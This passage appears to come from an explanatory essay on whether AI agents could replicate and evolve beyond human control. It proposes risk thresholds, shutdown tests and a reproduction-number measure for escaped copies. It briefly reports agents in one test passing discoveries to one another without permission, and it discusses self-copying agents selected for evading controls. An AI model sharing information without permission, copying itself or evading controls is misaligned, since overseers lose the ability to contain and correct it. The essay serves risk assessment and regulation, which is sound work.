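| Typical computer virus | Rarely | Yes | Yes, through escape from detection |
| Tierra's programs | Yes | Only inside a simulator | Mostly |

No AI system is known to combine all three outside human control. The agents in the Hugging Face incident passed useful discoveries to one another without permission, which is a little like inheritance, but they were running only because OpenAI had started the test.

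Reproduction is the main thing AI still lacks for evolution outside human control. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, recalls a meeting at which Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay replies that this can't happen until computers replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Taken literally, that would include making their own hardware, which is a long way off. But an escaped agent would not need to build computers if it could keep using ours, just as a virus uses a cell's machinery. The essay's condition is therefore a reasonable test of whether machines could replace us entirely, but too strict a test of whether they are dangerous.

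### Measurable thresholds

If the danger depends on whether these conditions come together, regulators need a way to tell when they have. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but hard to enforce as it stands. They would have assessors examine an AI agent together with its surrounding software and ask five questions:

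- Can it copy itself or start new instances?
- Do changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist?
- Can it produce new variants, for instance by rewriting itself or by further training?
- Does anything select among the variants, such as a benchmark, sales or success in evading controls?
- Can it act on the outside world through a browser, a command line, a cloud account or a robot?

Their example of why this is urgent is Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. An assessment of the original model alone would miss those changes. Rana and Singh would also require developers to record which earlier version each prompt, memory, tool and modified model came from. Developers could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They would also have to specify shutdown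 tests in advance and be able to revoke any variant.

These proposals are mostly rules that a system either meets or breaks, and Rana and Singh don't say how much persistence or selection would be too much. Epidemiologists estimate how many new infections each infection causes on average, and a similar number might help here. It would be the average number of working copies that each copy leaves without human approval, after people have removed the ones they find. At 0.9, a hundred escaped copies would leave about 900 more in total and then die out. At 1.1, they would grow to a million in about 97 rounds of copying. Nobody could measure the number exactly before an escape, since it depends partly on how quickly defenders respond, but even a rough estimate would show whether a particular safeguard was likely to push it below 1.
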